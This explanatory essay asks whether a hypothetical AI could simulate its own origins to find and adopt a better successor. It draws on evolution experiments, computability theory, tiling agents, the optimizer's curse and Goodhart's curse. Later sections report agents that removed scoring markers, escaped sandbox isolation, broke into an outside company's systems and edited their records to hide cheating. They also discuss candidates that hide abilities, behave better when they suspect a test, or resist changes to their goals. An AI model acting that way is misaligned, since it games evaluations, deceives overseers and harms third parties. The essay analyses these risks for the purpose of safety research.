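Citrate use evolved again in 17 of 3,212 replays, and never in cells from before generation 20,000. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the starting point mattered (*p* < 0.0001), although the largest alone fell short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.08).

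The laboratory had also run one replay by accident. In January 2003, the population's flask turned unusually cloudy, and the researchers threw the population away because they suspected contamination. They restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and it turned cloudy again within three weeks. About 1 per cent of the cells in that sample could already use citrate. Their share had been 19 per cent only 500 generations earlier, so they may have nearly died out before they took over.

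The replays show contingency in the sense that one event depended on an earlier one. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes this from the everyday sense of an unlikely event. Citrate use was contingent in both senses, because it remained very rare even after the earlier mutation. When Blount and his colleagues tested 280 more cultures of cells that had already produced citrate users, only two cultures produced them again. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, criticize treating the experiment as a demonstration of contingency, but agree that no other population in it evolved the ability in the following 20 years. All twelve populations lived under the same conditions, so the failure of the other eleven doesn't show how hard the change would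 be elsewhere.

The experiment suggests that an important branch point can look unremarkable. The earlier mutation had no known effect except to make citrate use more likely, and it arose more than 10,000 generations before the ability appeared. A tree search that changes the latest events first would take a long time to reach it. Pilot studies at many points might find it sooner.

This would take many runs because success was so rare. In the largest experiment, cells from generation 31,000 onwards succeeded in 4 of 800 replays, or 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a pilot study of 20 runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing no successes, and even 200 runs would have more than a one in three chance of producing none. Cells from generation 25,000 failed in all 236 attempts, although some from generation 20,000 succeeded. This may be because the population contained several lineages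 and only some of them carried the earlier mutation.

Even with complete genomes, biologists have struggled to identify the decisive events. Blount's sequencing suggested that at least two earlier mutations were involved, but *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) still described the full set of events that prepared the way as unknown. The replays also could not show that the change depended on the excess citrate in Davis's recipe, because every replay used citrate. A searcher that varies only what happens inside its laboratory could miss a decisive condition in the same way.

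This is weak evidence about human history. The researchers revived frozen bacteria, so they didn't have to reconstruct the past or model what would happen next. They also kept the environment constant and looked for one easily recognised trait in an organism that reproduces asexually. A searcher would have to reconstruct the engineers, and the society around their laboratory would develop differently in each run. We also can't use the success rate of 1 in 200 to estimate how often people would reinvent a training method, especially if several groups were already looking for one.

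The comparison works better for the searcher's own training, because developers commonly save copies of a model at intervals, much as Lenski's team froze its bacteria. If those copies survive along with the data and code, the searcher can restart from one and change what comes next without simulating any people. It could then find out whether its reluctance to gamble depended on a particular batch of training data, but not what its developers would have done without that data.

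## Can a system simulate itself?

A saved copy of an early AI gives the searcher an exact starting point, but the searcher then has to run whatever develops from it. An origin simulation that runs to its end therefore contains a mind like the searcher's own. Some critics consider it impossible for a system to simulate such a mind. They were objecting to a proposal that an early AI should simulate several futures of the Earth so that people could pick the best one. They argued that any such future would contain the AI itself or something equally capable, which the AI would have to simulate faster than real time to get results before the events happened. If the AI kept improving, it would also have to simulate its own smarter successors.

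An origin simulation has no such deadline, because it covers the past. A run that takes ten years to simulate a candidate's first year could still be useful. But speed determines how many runs the searcher can finish, so the objection is worth testing.

### How fast a simulated mind can run

The usual reply is that an AI may use only a small part of its computer. Let *f* be the share of the searcher's computer that a mind like its own takes up, and let *k* be the overhead, meaning the number of operations the searcher needs to simulate one of that mind's operations. Simulating the mind in real time would take *kf* of the computer. The searcher has 1 − *f* to spare, so the simulated mind runs at

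(1 − *f*)/(*kf*)

times real time.

| Share of the computer, *f* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 | 0.999 |

With an overhead of 10, a mind that takes up half the computer runs at a tenth of real time, and one that takes up 1 per cent runs about ten times faster than real time. A mind runs at exactly real time when its share of the computer is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the overhead, or about 9 per cent here. The objection therefore holds only for minds that use a large part of the computer. The overhead could be close to 1 if the searcher runs a candidate's program directly on its own hardware, and much higher if it has to imitate a different kind of chip.

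The formula leaves out the computation needed for the simulated world and assumes that the candidate is no larger than the searcher. If the searcher uses 1 per cent of its computer and a candidate needs 5 per cent, the speed at *k* = 10 falls from about ten times real time to about twice real time.

The objection is much stronger when the simulated mind has a computer as large as the searcher's and uses all of it, as it would if it started running its own origin simulations. The searcher then has to simulate a computer as large as its own using only part of its own, so the simulation's speed drops to (1 − *f*)/*k*, which is always slower than real time.

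This also limits how deep the simulations can go. Suppose *f* is 1 per cent, *k* is 10, and each candidate starts its own full-scale simulation one day after it appears. Ignoring the time needed to rerun the history before that, the first candidate starts its simulation after about a tenth of a real day. It then slows to a tenth of real time, so the candidate inside its simulation takes about one more real day to start its own. The next three take another 10, 100 and 1,000 real days respectively. After a year, only four candidates would have started a simulation, so the searcher would never have to run an infinite number of nested simulations.

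### How a program can contain its own description

Even if speed were not a problem, it can seem contradictory for a system to contain a complete model of itself, because that model would have to include a model of the model, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional theories of rational action avoid this problem by treating the agent as separate from its environment, so that it can model everything in full detail. A real agent is part of its environment, so its models must fit inside the thing they describe.

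For a program's own code, the mathematician Stephen Kleene found an exact solution, known as the second recursion theorem. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be anything a computer can do with an input *x* and a piece of code *y*, such as counting the instructions in *y* or running it for a million steps. For every such *Q* there is a program *e* that, given any input *x*, produces *Q*(*x*, *e*). In other words, *e* does the task to its own code. The proof builds *e* in three steps:

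1. Let *S*(*t*) be the program that, given *x*, runs program *t* on the pair (*t*, *x*). Writing *S*(*t*) only requires inserting the text of *t* into a template.
2. Write a program *k* that, given a pair (*t*, *x*), computes *Q*(*x*, *S*(*t*)).
3. Let *e* be *S*(*k*). Given *x*, it runs *k* on (*k*, *x*), which produces *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)), and that is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

The regress never starts, because *e* contains only one copy of the text of *k*, which it both runs as a program and uses as data to rebuild its own code.

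A searcher can reason about a complete copy of its own program. Simulating itself is harder because its state also includes everything in its memory, which changes as it works.

### Wolpert's proof of self-simulation

*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) extends Kleene's idea from programs to universes. Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, and assumes that time moves in steps and that each state fully determines the next. He also assumes that a program can calculate how the universe develops (the physical Church–Turing thesis) and that the computer inside it can run any program (which he calls the reverse thesis). The computer's memory is finite at any moment but can always grow.

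Under these assumptions, a universe can simulate itself. For any length of time Δ*t*, some program is certain to finish and output the state of the entire universe after Δ*t*, including the computer running the program. To prove this, let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the state of the universe after Δ*t* if its environment starts as *x* and its computer starts with program *y*. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that computes *Q*(*x*, *y*) with its own code in place of *y*.

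Wolpert also proves that the program always finishes later than Δ*t*. If it finished by then, the computer's memory at Δ*t* would have to hold descriptions of both the environment and that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

Wolpert's simplest example without outside help shows how the delay makes self-simulation possible. The computer records the starting state of its environment, cuts itself off from the outside and does nothing but count until Δ*t*, so its own state at that moment is very easy to describe. Afterwards, it works out what the environment was like at Δ*t* and adds the description of itself. He concedes that this looks a little like cheating, and gives another version in which the computer works the whole time. It computes the state of the universe at one moment, finishes at a later moment, then computes the state at that moment, and so on without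 ever catching up.

A searcher that simulates its past can accept this delay, since the events are already over. Memory could be a bigger problem, because a computer whose memory is full of incompressible data can't also store an exact copy of that data. But the searcher probably had much less memory at its origin. If it began with one petabyte and now has 1,000, a complete copy of its early memory would take up 0.1 per cent of its current memory.

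The proof shows only that self-simulation is logically possible. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets his conditions, and he leaves open how much longer than Δ*t* the calculation would take. He also asks whether quantum mechanics might prevent exact self-simulation, because unknown quantum states can't be copied. A searcher would also face Vazza's physical limits and need to know the exact starting state, which surviving records won't provide.

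The delay applies only to exact simulations. People often predict their own future states by ignoring almost every detail, as when someone expects to be asleep by midnight. A searcher could likewise use a simplified model of itself that runs far ahead of real time, but the model might miss the details that make one candidate better than another.

### What no general method can predict

A searcher would like to know everything a candidate will ever do, but running it for a finite time cannot settle that. The best-known limit here is the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, *H*, existed, Kleene's theorem would let someone write a program *D* that obtains its own code, uses *H* to predict whether it will stop, and does the opposite. *H* would then be wrong about *D*, so *H*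 cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. No general method can always tell whether a program has a given property if the property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no method can correctly tell, for every possible candidate, whether it would ever give a certain dangerous order. Wolpert uses the theorem to show that no general method can identify which universes can simulate themselves.

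These theorems rule out methods that work for every program, but many particular programs are easy to check. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops will clearly never launch a missile. A searcher could prefer candidates whose designs it can analyse, though it would then miss good candidates whose designs it can't.

The theorems also allow a searcher to answer questions with a time limit. To find out whether a candidate gives the dangerous order within thirty simulated years in one particular world, the searcher can run that world for thirty simulated years. For some programs, no method is much faster than running them. The run shows only what happens in that period, so a candidate that hasn't given the order after thirty years might still give it in the thirty-first.

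An isolated computer with a fixed number of bits must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself for ever. In principle, this makes it possible to answer even questions about what the computer will ever do, with no time limit. But this doesn't help in practice, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

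The program *D* also illustrates a problem with predicting oneself. If a searcher resolves to do the opposite of whatever its simulation predicts, no simulation that finishes before the searcher acts can be right. Wolpert's exact simulation avoids this contradiction because it finishes too late. A candidate in a simulated history can't defy the searcher's predictions in this way unless it learns what they are.

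### Does undecidability rule out simulating the universe?

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits of this kind make it impossible to simulate the universe. The paper treats a future theory of quantum gravity, from which space and time would emerge, as a formal system, meaning a finite list of axioms with rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and can't prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own statements either.

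They then claim that some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. To account for them, they add an "external truth predicate", a source of truths that no program could generate, and say it exists in nature. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out. They conclude that our universe can't be a simulation.

They also rely on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which they take to mean that every statement above a certain complexity is undecidable. That reading is too strong. As Wolpert describes the theorem, it rules out proving that a particular sequence has a complexity above some small value. Other facts about complex objects can be easy to prove. A random million-digit number is extremely complex, but proving that it equals itself is trivial.

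The main objection is that running a process doesn't require proving every truth about it. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will settle down, yet any computer can run the game one step at a time. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if getting from one physical state to the next required solving an undecidable problem. Redden finds no evidence that any physical process requires this.

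Faizal and colleagues support their case with undecidable problems from physics, such as whether a material has a spectral gap, a difference between its lowest energy and the next level up. No algorithm can determine this for every possible quantum material. But that result concerns idealised materials of infinite size, and a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite sample. *Timeless Projection and Counterspace*, an unreviewed preprint, similarly distinguishes computing every truth about the deepest level of reality from approximating what people can observe.

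Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, praised the paper but asked for a clearer statement that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature and not specifically to people. In *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”* (2026), Faizal and colleagues agreed. They compared unprovable truths with solutions of Einstein's equations, which hold whether or not anyone has written them down. The comparison doesn't answer Redden's objection, because a truth can hold in nature without affecting what happens next. His objection looks decisive against the argument in its present form.

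Even if the argument were sound, missing truths about the universe would be a problem for a searcher only if they changed the history it wanted to study. The 2025 paper endorses an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed program can reach. If so, simulated engineers might not have ideas that real engineers would have had. The 2026 reply leaves open whether human thought is non-algorithmic. Candidates that run on ordinary computers wouldn't raise this problem, since they are already programs.

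### Trusting a successor

A searcher looking for a successor better than itself can't expect to predict everything the successor will do. If it could easily work out every decision in advance, it could make those decisions itself. It therefore needs some general reason to trust the successor.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed basing this trust on proof. His Gödel machine, after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is named, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and another program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its goal, its initial code and what it knows about its environment. Including its own code doesn't make the description circular. The machine can change its code only after proving that switching immediately would bring higher expected utility than keeping the current code.

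If the machine keeps its current code, it can continue searching, so the proof also has to show that waiting for a better replacement isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. The new code can replace every part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

However, the machine has to ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement, even if it has unlimited computing power. A realistic machine also has to find the proof within its limits of time and memory. These requirements would exclude many of the candidates that origin simulations produce. A thousand successful runs wouldn't justify adopting a candidate unless the machine could prove from its axioms what those runs implied about the real world.

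Proof creates another difficulty when the successor also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build similar agents, which build similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, the central question is how the original agent can trust that later ones will keep similar goals.

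Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a formal system *T* that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. It doesn't know which actions the successor will take, only that the successor will first prove each one safe. To trust the successor in general, the agent has to establish, for every action *a*:

if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

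Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this, even though it looks obvious. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. A system such as *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. The agent could therefore prove the rule for every action only if *T* proved that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent can avoid the problem by approving only successors that use a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T* with the added assumption that everything *T* proves is true. An agent that reasons in *T*<sub>1</sub> can trust a successor that reasons in *T*, but that successor can't trust another that also reasons in *T*. With ten such assumptions stacked, the chain could last ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded the problem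 as only partly solved.

The obstacle may matter less for a superintelligence that, like people, acts on strong evidence instead of certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

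*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a more practical method. The system accepts a change to itself only if the change passes a statistical test, and all the tests share a fixed error budget. If the budget is a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a bad change, the system could allow a 2.5 per cent risk on the first change, 1.25 per cent on the next and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. But the system can change only a small adapter and the software around a language model, not the model itself, so the tests can only select among behaviours the model can already produce. Replacing the system that runs the search with a candidate from another history would be a much larger change.

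The paper also points out that a self-modifying agent breaks the usual assumptions behind statistical guarantees, because it produces its own data and its own evaluator. The same applies to a searcher that tests candidates in worlds it creates. If a candidate completes 1,000 independent runs without failing, the searcher can be 95 per cent confident that the candidate would fail in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such runs. But if the simulated world leaves out whatever would cause the failure, that figure is little evidence of how often the candidate would fail in the real world.

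### Stopping before the AI appears

A searcher could avoid many of these problems by stopping each run just before a powerful AI appears and reasoning about the rest. This might save a lot of computation. In the earlier example, simulating 10,000 people takes 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. If an AI used 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, simulating its first ten years would take as much computation as simulating those people for a century. Stopping early also prevents candidates from starting simulations of their own.

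It may be safer as well. A capable AI that suspected it was in a simulation could hide its abilities or offer the searcher ideas that served its own goals. The searcher could inspect every simulated computer, but might not be able to tell a weak AI from a strong one pretending to be weak.

Choosing when to stop the simulation is difficult because laboratories build many weaker systems before a powerful one, and those systems may help write the code for their successors. Stopping when people first build computers would be safe, but it would leave out nearly every decision about AI. Stopping just before a dangerous system acts would include those decisions, but the searcher would have to recognise the danger in time. The searcher could also simulate only histories in which the first powerful AI soon shuts itself down. In many of these, someone else would switch on a different one, and the searcher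 would have the same problem a few years later.

The main loss from stopping a run early is that the searcher gets only the plans, code and training data for a candidate system, not a working one. It can still count how often laboratories choose a given design, which helps to show which of its own features depended on its makers' chance decisions. But it has to judge from the plans how good the finished system would have been. In the earlier example, a judgement of a new design had to be more than about 92 per cent accurate to have any value. If judgements are 95 per cent accurate after complete runs but 85 per cent accurate from plans alone, stopping early removes all their value.

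The searcher could instead take the plans out of the simulation, train the system separately and test it under controlled conditions. This would show what the design can do, but not what the candidate would have learned from living in the simulation. If a candidate became good at predicting people by working with them for thirty years, a copy that had never met them might lack the skill the searcher wanted.

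## Choosing and adopting a better version

Once the searcher has a working candidate, it must decide whether the candidate is better than itself. This again raises the question of what a system should improve toward, which *The Eon of Simulation* answers by drawing on evolution. Nobody gave evolution a goal, yet organisms that could predict and control their surroundings lasted longer and left more copies, and minds eventually developed from them. The essay concludes that improvement depends less on stating the goal better than on a world where useful adaptations give an advantage.

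That answer is incomplete for a searcher. In a simulated world left to itself, candidates succeed by surviving and spreading, so a candidate that seized control of its world would do very well, whatever its goals. The searcher still needs its own standard for judging candidates.

Ability alone can't settle which candidate is better, because candidates can be good at different things. Suppose one candidate scores 90 at mathematics and 60 at predicting people, while another scores 70 and 85. The first has the higher weighted average only if mathematics gets more than about 56 per cent of the weight. The right weights depend on what the searcher wants to do. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. A searcher can check a proof it could never have found, but it may not be able to tell a brilliant long-term plan from a bad one.

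### Ranking by present goals

A searcher that ranks candidates by its present goals can become more capable, but Bostrom argues that it has reason to resist a change of values. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot would resist anyone who tried to make it want to play checkers too.

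However, resisting any change in values could lead the robot to reject a version that would serve its current values better. Suppose the robot plays 1,000 games of chess a day and wins 600. A candidate that wins 90 per cent of its chess games but spends 40 per cent of its time on checkers would win only 540, so the robot should reject it. If the candidate spent only 20 per cent of its time on checkers, it would win 720, and the robot should accept it despite its different values. The robot would do better still if it could copy the candidate's skill at chess without its interest in checkers.

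Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a formal version of the argument for preserving goals. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. In one of their examples, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum. If it judged the future by the new function, it would make the change and stop caring about chess, which is a disaster by its current function. A searcher that chose among candidates by how satisfied each was with its own life would make the same mistake, and might choose the one whose goals were easiest to satisfy.

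According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the proof also assumes that the agent's goals don't favour self-modification. The review notes that some common learning algorithms violate the other two conditions. For example, a model-free agent learns which actions have brought reward without predicting their consequences, so it never compares futures by its current goals. A searcher that simulates history does predict consequences, but it may be bad at predicting what a candidate from another history would do once in charge.

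In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would not favour cognitive enhancement, though the same calculations do show a bias towards preserving desires. If this is right, a searcher about which we know nothing is more likely to protect its goals than to look for a better version of itself. We can infer little from Gallow's model about a searcher whose makers trained it to improve, since its desires were not chosen at random.

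The bias also doesn't apply in every case. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Each press of that button makes it want to press only the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand one restores its original desire. The agent should still press the left-hand button, because otherwise it would never get to press that button.

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more realistic exception. An agent might give itself a real desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and then show others that it has this desire. If they believe the agent would retaliate, they may leave it alone. A searcher that expected to meet hostile superintelligences might therefore prefer a candidate with this desire, even if the searcher lacks it.

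### Letting the search revise its goals

A searcher might also want to revise its goals because it suspects that its makers expressed them badly. It would then need another standard to tell whether a change corrects the goals or corrupts them. Judging each simulated history by how satisfied its people are would be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a powerful machine told to satisfy human desires might find it easiest to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. A searcher using this standard could rank a history containing such a machine first.

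The searcher could instead ask what its makers wanted, but people are often wrong about their own preferences. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

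Muehlhauser and Helm therefore favour standards based on what people would want under better conditions. A person may want cake and also wish not to want it. With more information and time to reflect, that person might adjust particular desires and general principles until they fitted together. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies this idea to humanity as a whole. It relies on the wishes that people would share if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

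| Standard | What it could correct | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What the makers wanted at the time | Mistakes in how they wrote the goals | What they wanted, since people misjudge their own motives |
| What the makers would want on reflection | Ignorance and conflicting desires | Which method of reflection to use |
| What humanity would want on reflection | The narrow outlook of a few makers | Whose values to include, and how far they would agree |

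An origin simulation might help with the second and third standards. The searcher could give its simulated makers time and information, then run their reflection 100 times with different chance events. If 95 runs ended with nearly the same values, chance events during reflection would seem to matter little. If the runs split evenly between two sets of values, the searcher would have no obvious reason to prefer either. Agreement among the runs would not prove that real people would reach the same conclusions, because every run would share the errors in the searcher's model of them. Muehlhauser and Helm also ask whether anyone could carry out such an extrapolation without unacceptable harm.

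None of these standards gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to change. A searcher will defer to its makers' considered wishes only if doing so serves its present goals.

### Why the best score is too high

Whatever standard the searcher uses, its scores will contain errors, and the candidate with the highest score will tend to be one whose score is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option should be worth less on average than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased before the choice.

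Suppose 1,000 candidates are all worth 100 units, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will on average be about 132, or 3.2 standard deviations too high. A searcher who trusted this score would expect to gain 32 units by switching from a design worth 100, but would gain nothing. The error grows with the number of candidates, averaging about 1.5 standard deviations with ten, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million.

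The usual remedy is to move each score towards the average. If the candidates' true values have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the noise has standard deviation *n*, the best estimate of a candidate's value is

*m* + (score − *m*) × *s*<sup>2</sup> / (*s*<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup>).

This follows from Bayes' rule when both the values and the noise are normally distributed. Suppose the candidates are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 1,000 scores will be about 126. The formula divides that score's distance from 90 by five, so the candidate's estimated value is about 97. The searcher is worth 100 by the same standard, so it should keep its present design.

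If the searcher runs each candidate 25 times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 10 to 2. The best average score is then about 107, the corrected estimate is about 105, and switching is worthwhile. The extra runs help the searcher choose better and reduce how much it has to discount the winner's score.

To make the correction, the searcher must know how large the errors are and how they behave. Demski and Garrabrant note that calculating the expected error by Bayes' rule often takes too much computation. A wrong assumption about rare, very large errors can also be serious. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports an experiment in which each option's score was its true value plus an independent error. The researchers chose the highest-scoring option from groups of up to 65,536 and repeated this 100 times. With normally distributed errors, the true value of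 the chosen option kept rising as the groups grew. But when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, in which enormous values are much more common, the chosen option was never significantly better than an average one, because the option with the largest error nearly always won.

### When candidates exploit the measure

Random noise is easier to handle because it doesn't depend on what a candidate does. A candidate can also cause a scoring error by exploiting a weakness in the scoring method, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers that the scoring program looked for. Running such a candidate 25 times would not help, since it would get the same false score each time.

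Suppose one candidate in 1,000 can reliably obtain a false score higher than any honest one. A search of ten candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of including one like this, and a search of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. With 10,000 candidates, the top score will almost certainly be false. The searcher would need to understand how each score arose before it could trust the winner. More capable candidates may also be better at finding weaknesses in the test, so the error grows with the capability the searcher wants to measure.

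*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) uses Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's curse" for the general problem. The curse combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Someone who optimises a measure of a goal also tends to find the cases where the measure and the goal differ most.

A measure can also fail at extremes even when no candidate cheats. Among ordinary candidates, those that resolve the most disputes might be the best at understanding people, but an extremely powerful candidate might resolve every dispute by frightening everyone into silence. Demski and Garrabrant consider such failures harder to anticipate than noise, because the relationship between measure and goal can change sharply outside the range the searcher has checked.

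The searcher can limit the damage from overestimated scores by choosing more cautiously. It first finds a source of candidates whose scores it trusts to be only slightly too high on average, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction instead of taking the top one. If the average overestimate is at most *c* and the searcher picks from the top fraction *f*, the expected overestimate of its choice is at most *c*/*f*, since in the worst case all the error is in the top group. With *c* equal to 1 unit, picking from the best tenth limits the expected error to 10 units. Taking the single best of 1,000 raises the limit to 1,000 units, which is useless when the design is worth about 100. The drawback of this method is that the searcher gives up most of the exceptional candidates, which were the reason for running a large search.

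### From the simulated world to the real one

Even an honest candidate with an accurate score may succeed only in the simulated world that produced it. Robot engineers regularly face this problem because contact, friction and delays in a real machine never match the simulation exactly. They train in simulation because it is fast. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, notes that thousands of simulated robots can together train one method of walking within minutes.

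In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The simulated hand averaged about 43 successes in a row, out of a maximum of 50, and the real hand averaged about 19. Even that result depended on training in many versions of the simulation, with random changes to properties such as friction and the block's weight. A hand trained without those changes averaged about one success in reality.

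A searcher could copy this technique by testing candidates in worlds with different economies, laws and rival machines. A candidate that did well in all of them would be less likely to depend on a quirk of one. But the searcher can vary only the features it knows about. The engineers could also measure how much performance they lost on a real hand. To do the same, a searcher would have to run the candidate outside the simulation, which is the risky step it wanted evidence about.

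Some abilities should transfer from simulation to the real world better than others. Any short proofs a candidate finds in a simulated laboratory are just as valid outside it, but its skill at negotiation may not transfer if the simulated people didn't behave like real ones. *The Eon of Simulation* attributes the rapid progress of language models partly to this kind of transfer, because the text they learn from is a faithful, though partial, record of human thought. According to the essay, testing in the real world avoids the problem of transfer, but it is slow, expensive and hard to undo. A searcher could limit the risk by giving a candidate small tasks first, though a few months of routine work would reveal little about how it would handle a war.

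### Candidates that suspect a test

A candidate might also behave differently if it suspects that someone is ranking it. Current AI systems already show a similar effect. Habdank summarises experiments published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The models' reasoning often showed that they suspected a test, and this suspicion reduced covert actions, which are a sign that a model may be secretly pursuing its own goals. In separate stress tests of 16 models, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Every situation in those stress tests was artificial, so Claude's behaviour varied with its judgement of the situation.

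In 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents misbehaved in ways that this pattern alone wouldn't predict. They got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Habdank, attempts to cheat on their tasks were a primary cause. Investigators who read the agents' messages found that some had recognised the activity as unethical and joined in anyway. Some also tried to edit their own records to hide that they had seen an answer. Being evaluated evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and it can give a system a reason to attack the scoring method.

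These findings carry over only in part. Today's tests often contain artificial details that reveal that they are tests, and today's models have been trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI. A candidate that had spent thirty years in a detailed simulated society might see fewer clues, but it would be far better at noticing them, and it could know the simulation argument. It might also perform badly on purpose so that it could stay in its own world. How it should act if it might be in a simulation is a problem for decision theory.

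Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of acceptable goals when candidates suspect they are being tested. Suppose 10 per cent of candidates have goals that the searcher would find unacceptable. Candidates with acceptable goals behave well in 99 per cent of runs, and the others in only 20 per cent when they suspect nothing. A good run then reduces the probability that a candidate's goals are unacceptable from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If suspicion makes the second group behave well in 95 per cent of runs, a good run reduces that probability only to about 9.6 per cent.

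The searcher has one advantage over today's testers because it controls everything in the simulation. It could copy a candidate at a critical moment, remove the suspicion from one copy, and compare what the two copies do. To do this, it would need to find and edit a single belief in a mind perhaps as complex as its own, without changing anything else that affects the decision.

### Improvement or replacement

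If a candidate passes all these tests, the searcher could copy one of the candidate's abilities into its own design, retrain itself with the candidate's methods, or hand over its resources to the candidate and shut down. The last option seems more like replacement than self-improvement, because none of the searcher's code or memory has to survive.

Self-improvement includes making a better successor, so it would count if the searcher handed over to a more capable system that was unlike itself but reliably pursued the same goals. A change that made the searcher abandon its goals for new ones would not count, even if it altered only one line of code. A searcher that valued its own survival or memories would judge the handover differently, because a successor that didn't preserve them would fail to achieve one of its goals.

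Salib's warning about separate successors applies strongly to adopting a whole candidate, because the candidate's goals developed in another history and any match with the searcher's goals is partly luck. Copying only one ability is easier to undo, but the searcher may miss part of the candidate's advantage if that ability depends on the rest of the candidate's mind.

Small errors become more serious when the searcher goes through the loop repeatedly. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations: minor faults are hard to detect, and they may build up until the system misjudges the quality of its own successors. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied a related problem by dropping Everitt and colleagues' assumption of perfect rationality. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step, and each later step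 counts for γ times as much as the one before. It always chooses an action within ε of the best. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the most future value that it could have lost is

min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the whole future is worth at most 100 units. The possible loss starts at 0.01, grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 917. It grows because the agent discounts future harm. The agent can overlook a change that will do 1.5 units of harm in 500 steps, because that harm counts as a loss of only 0.01 today.

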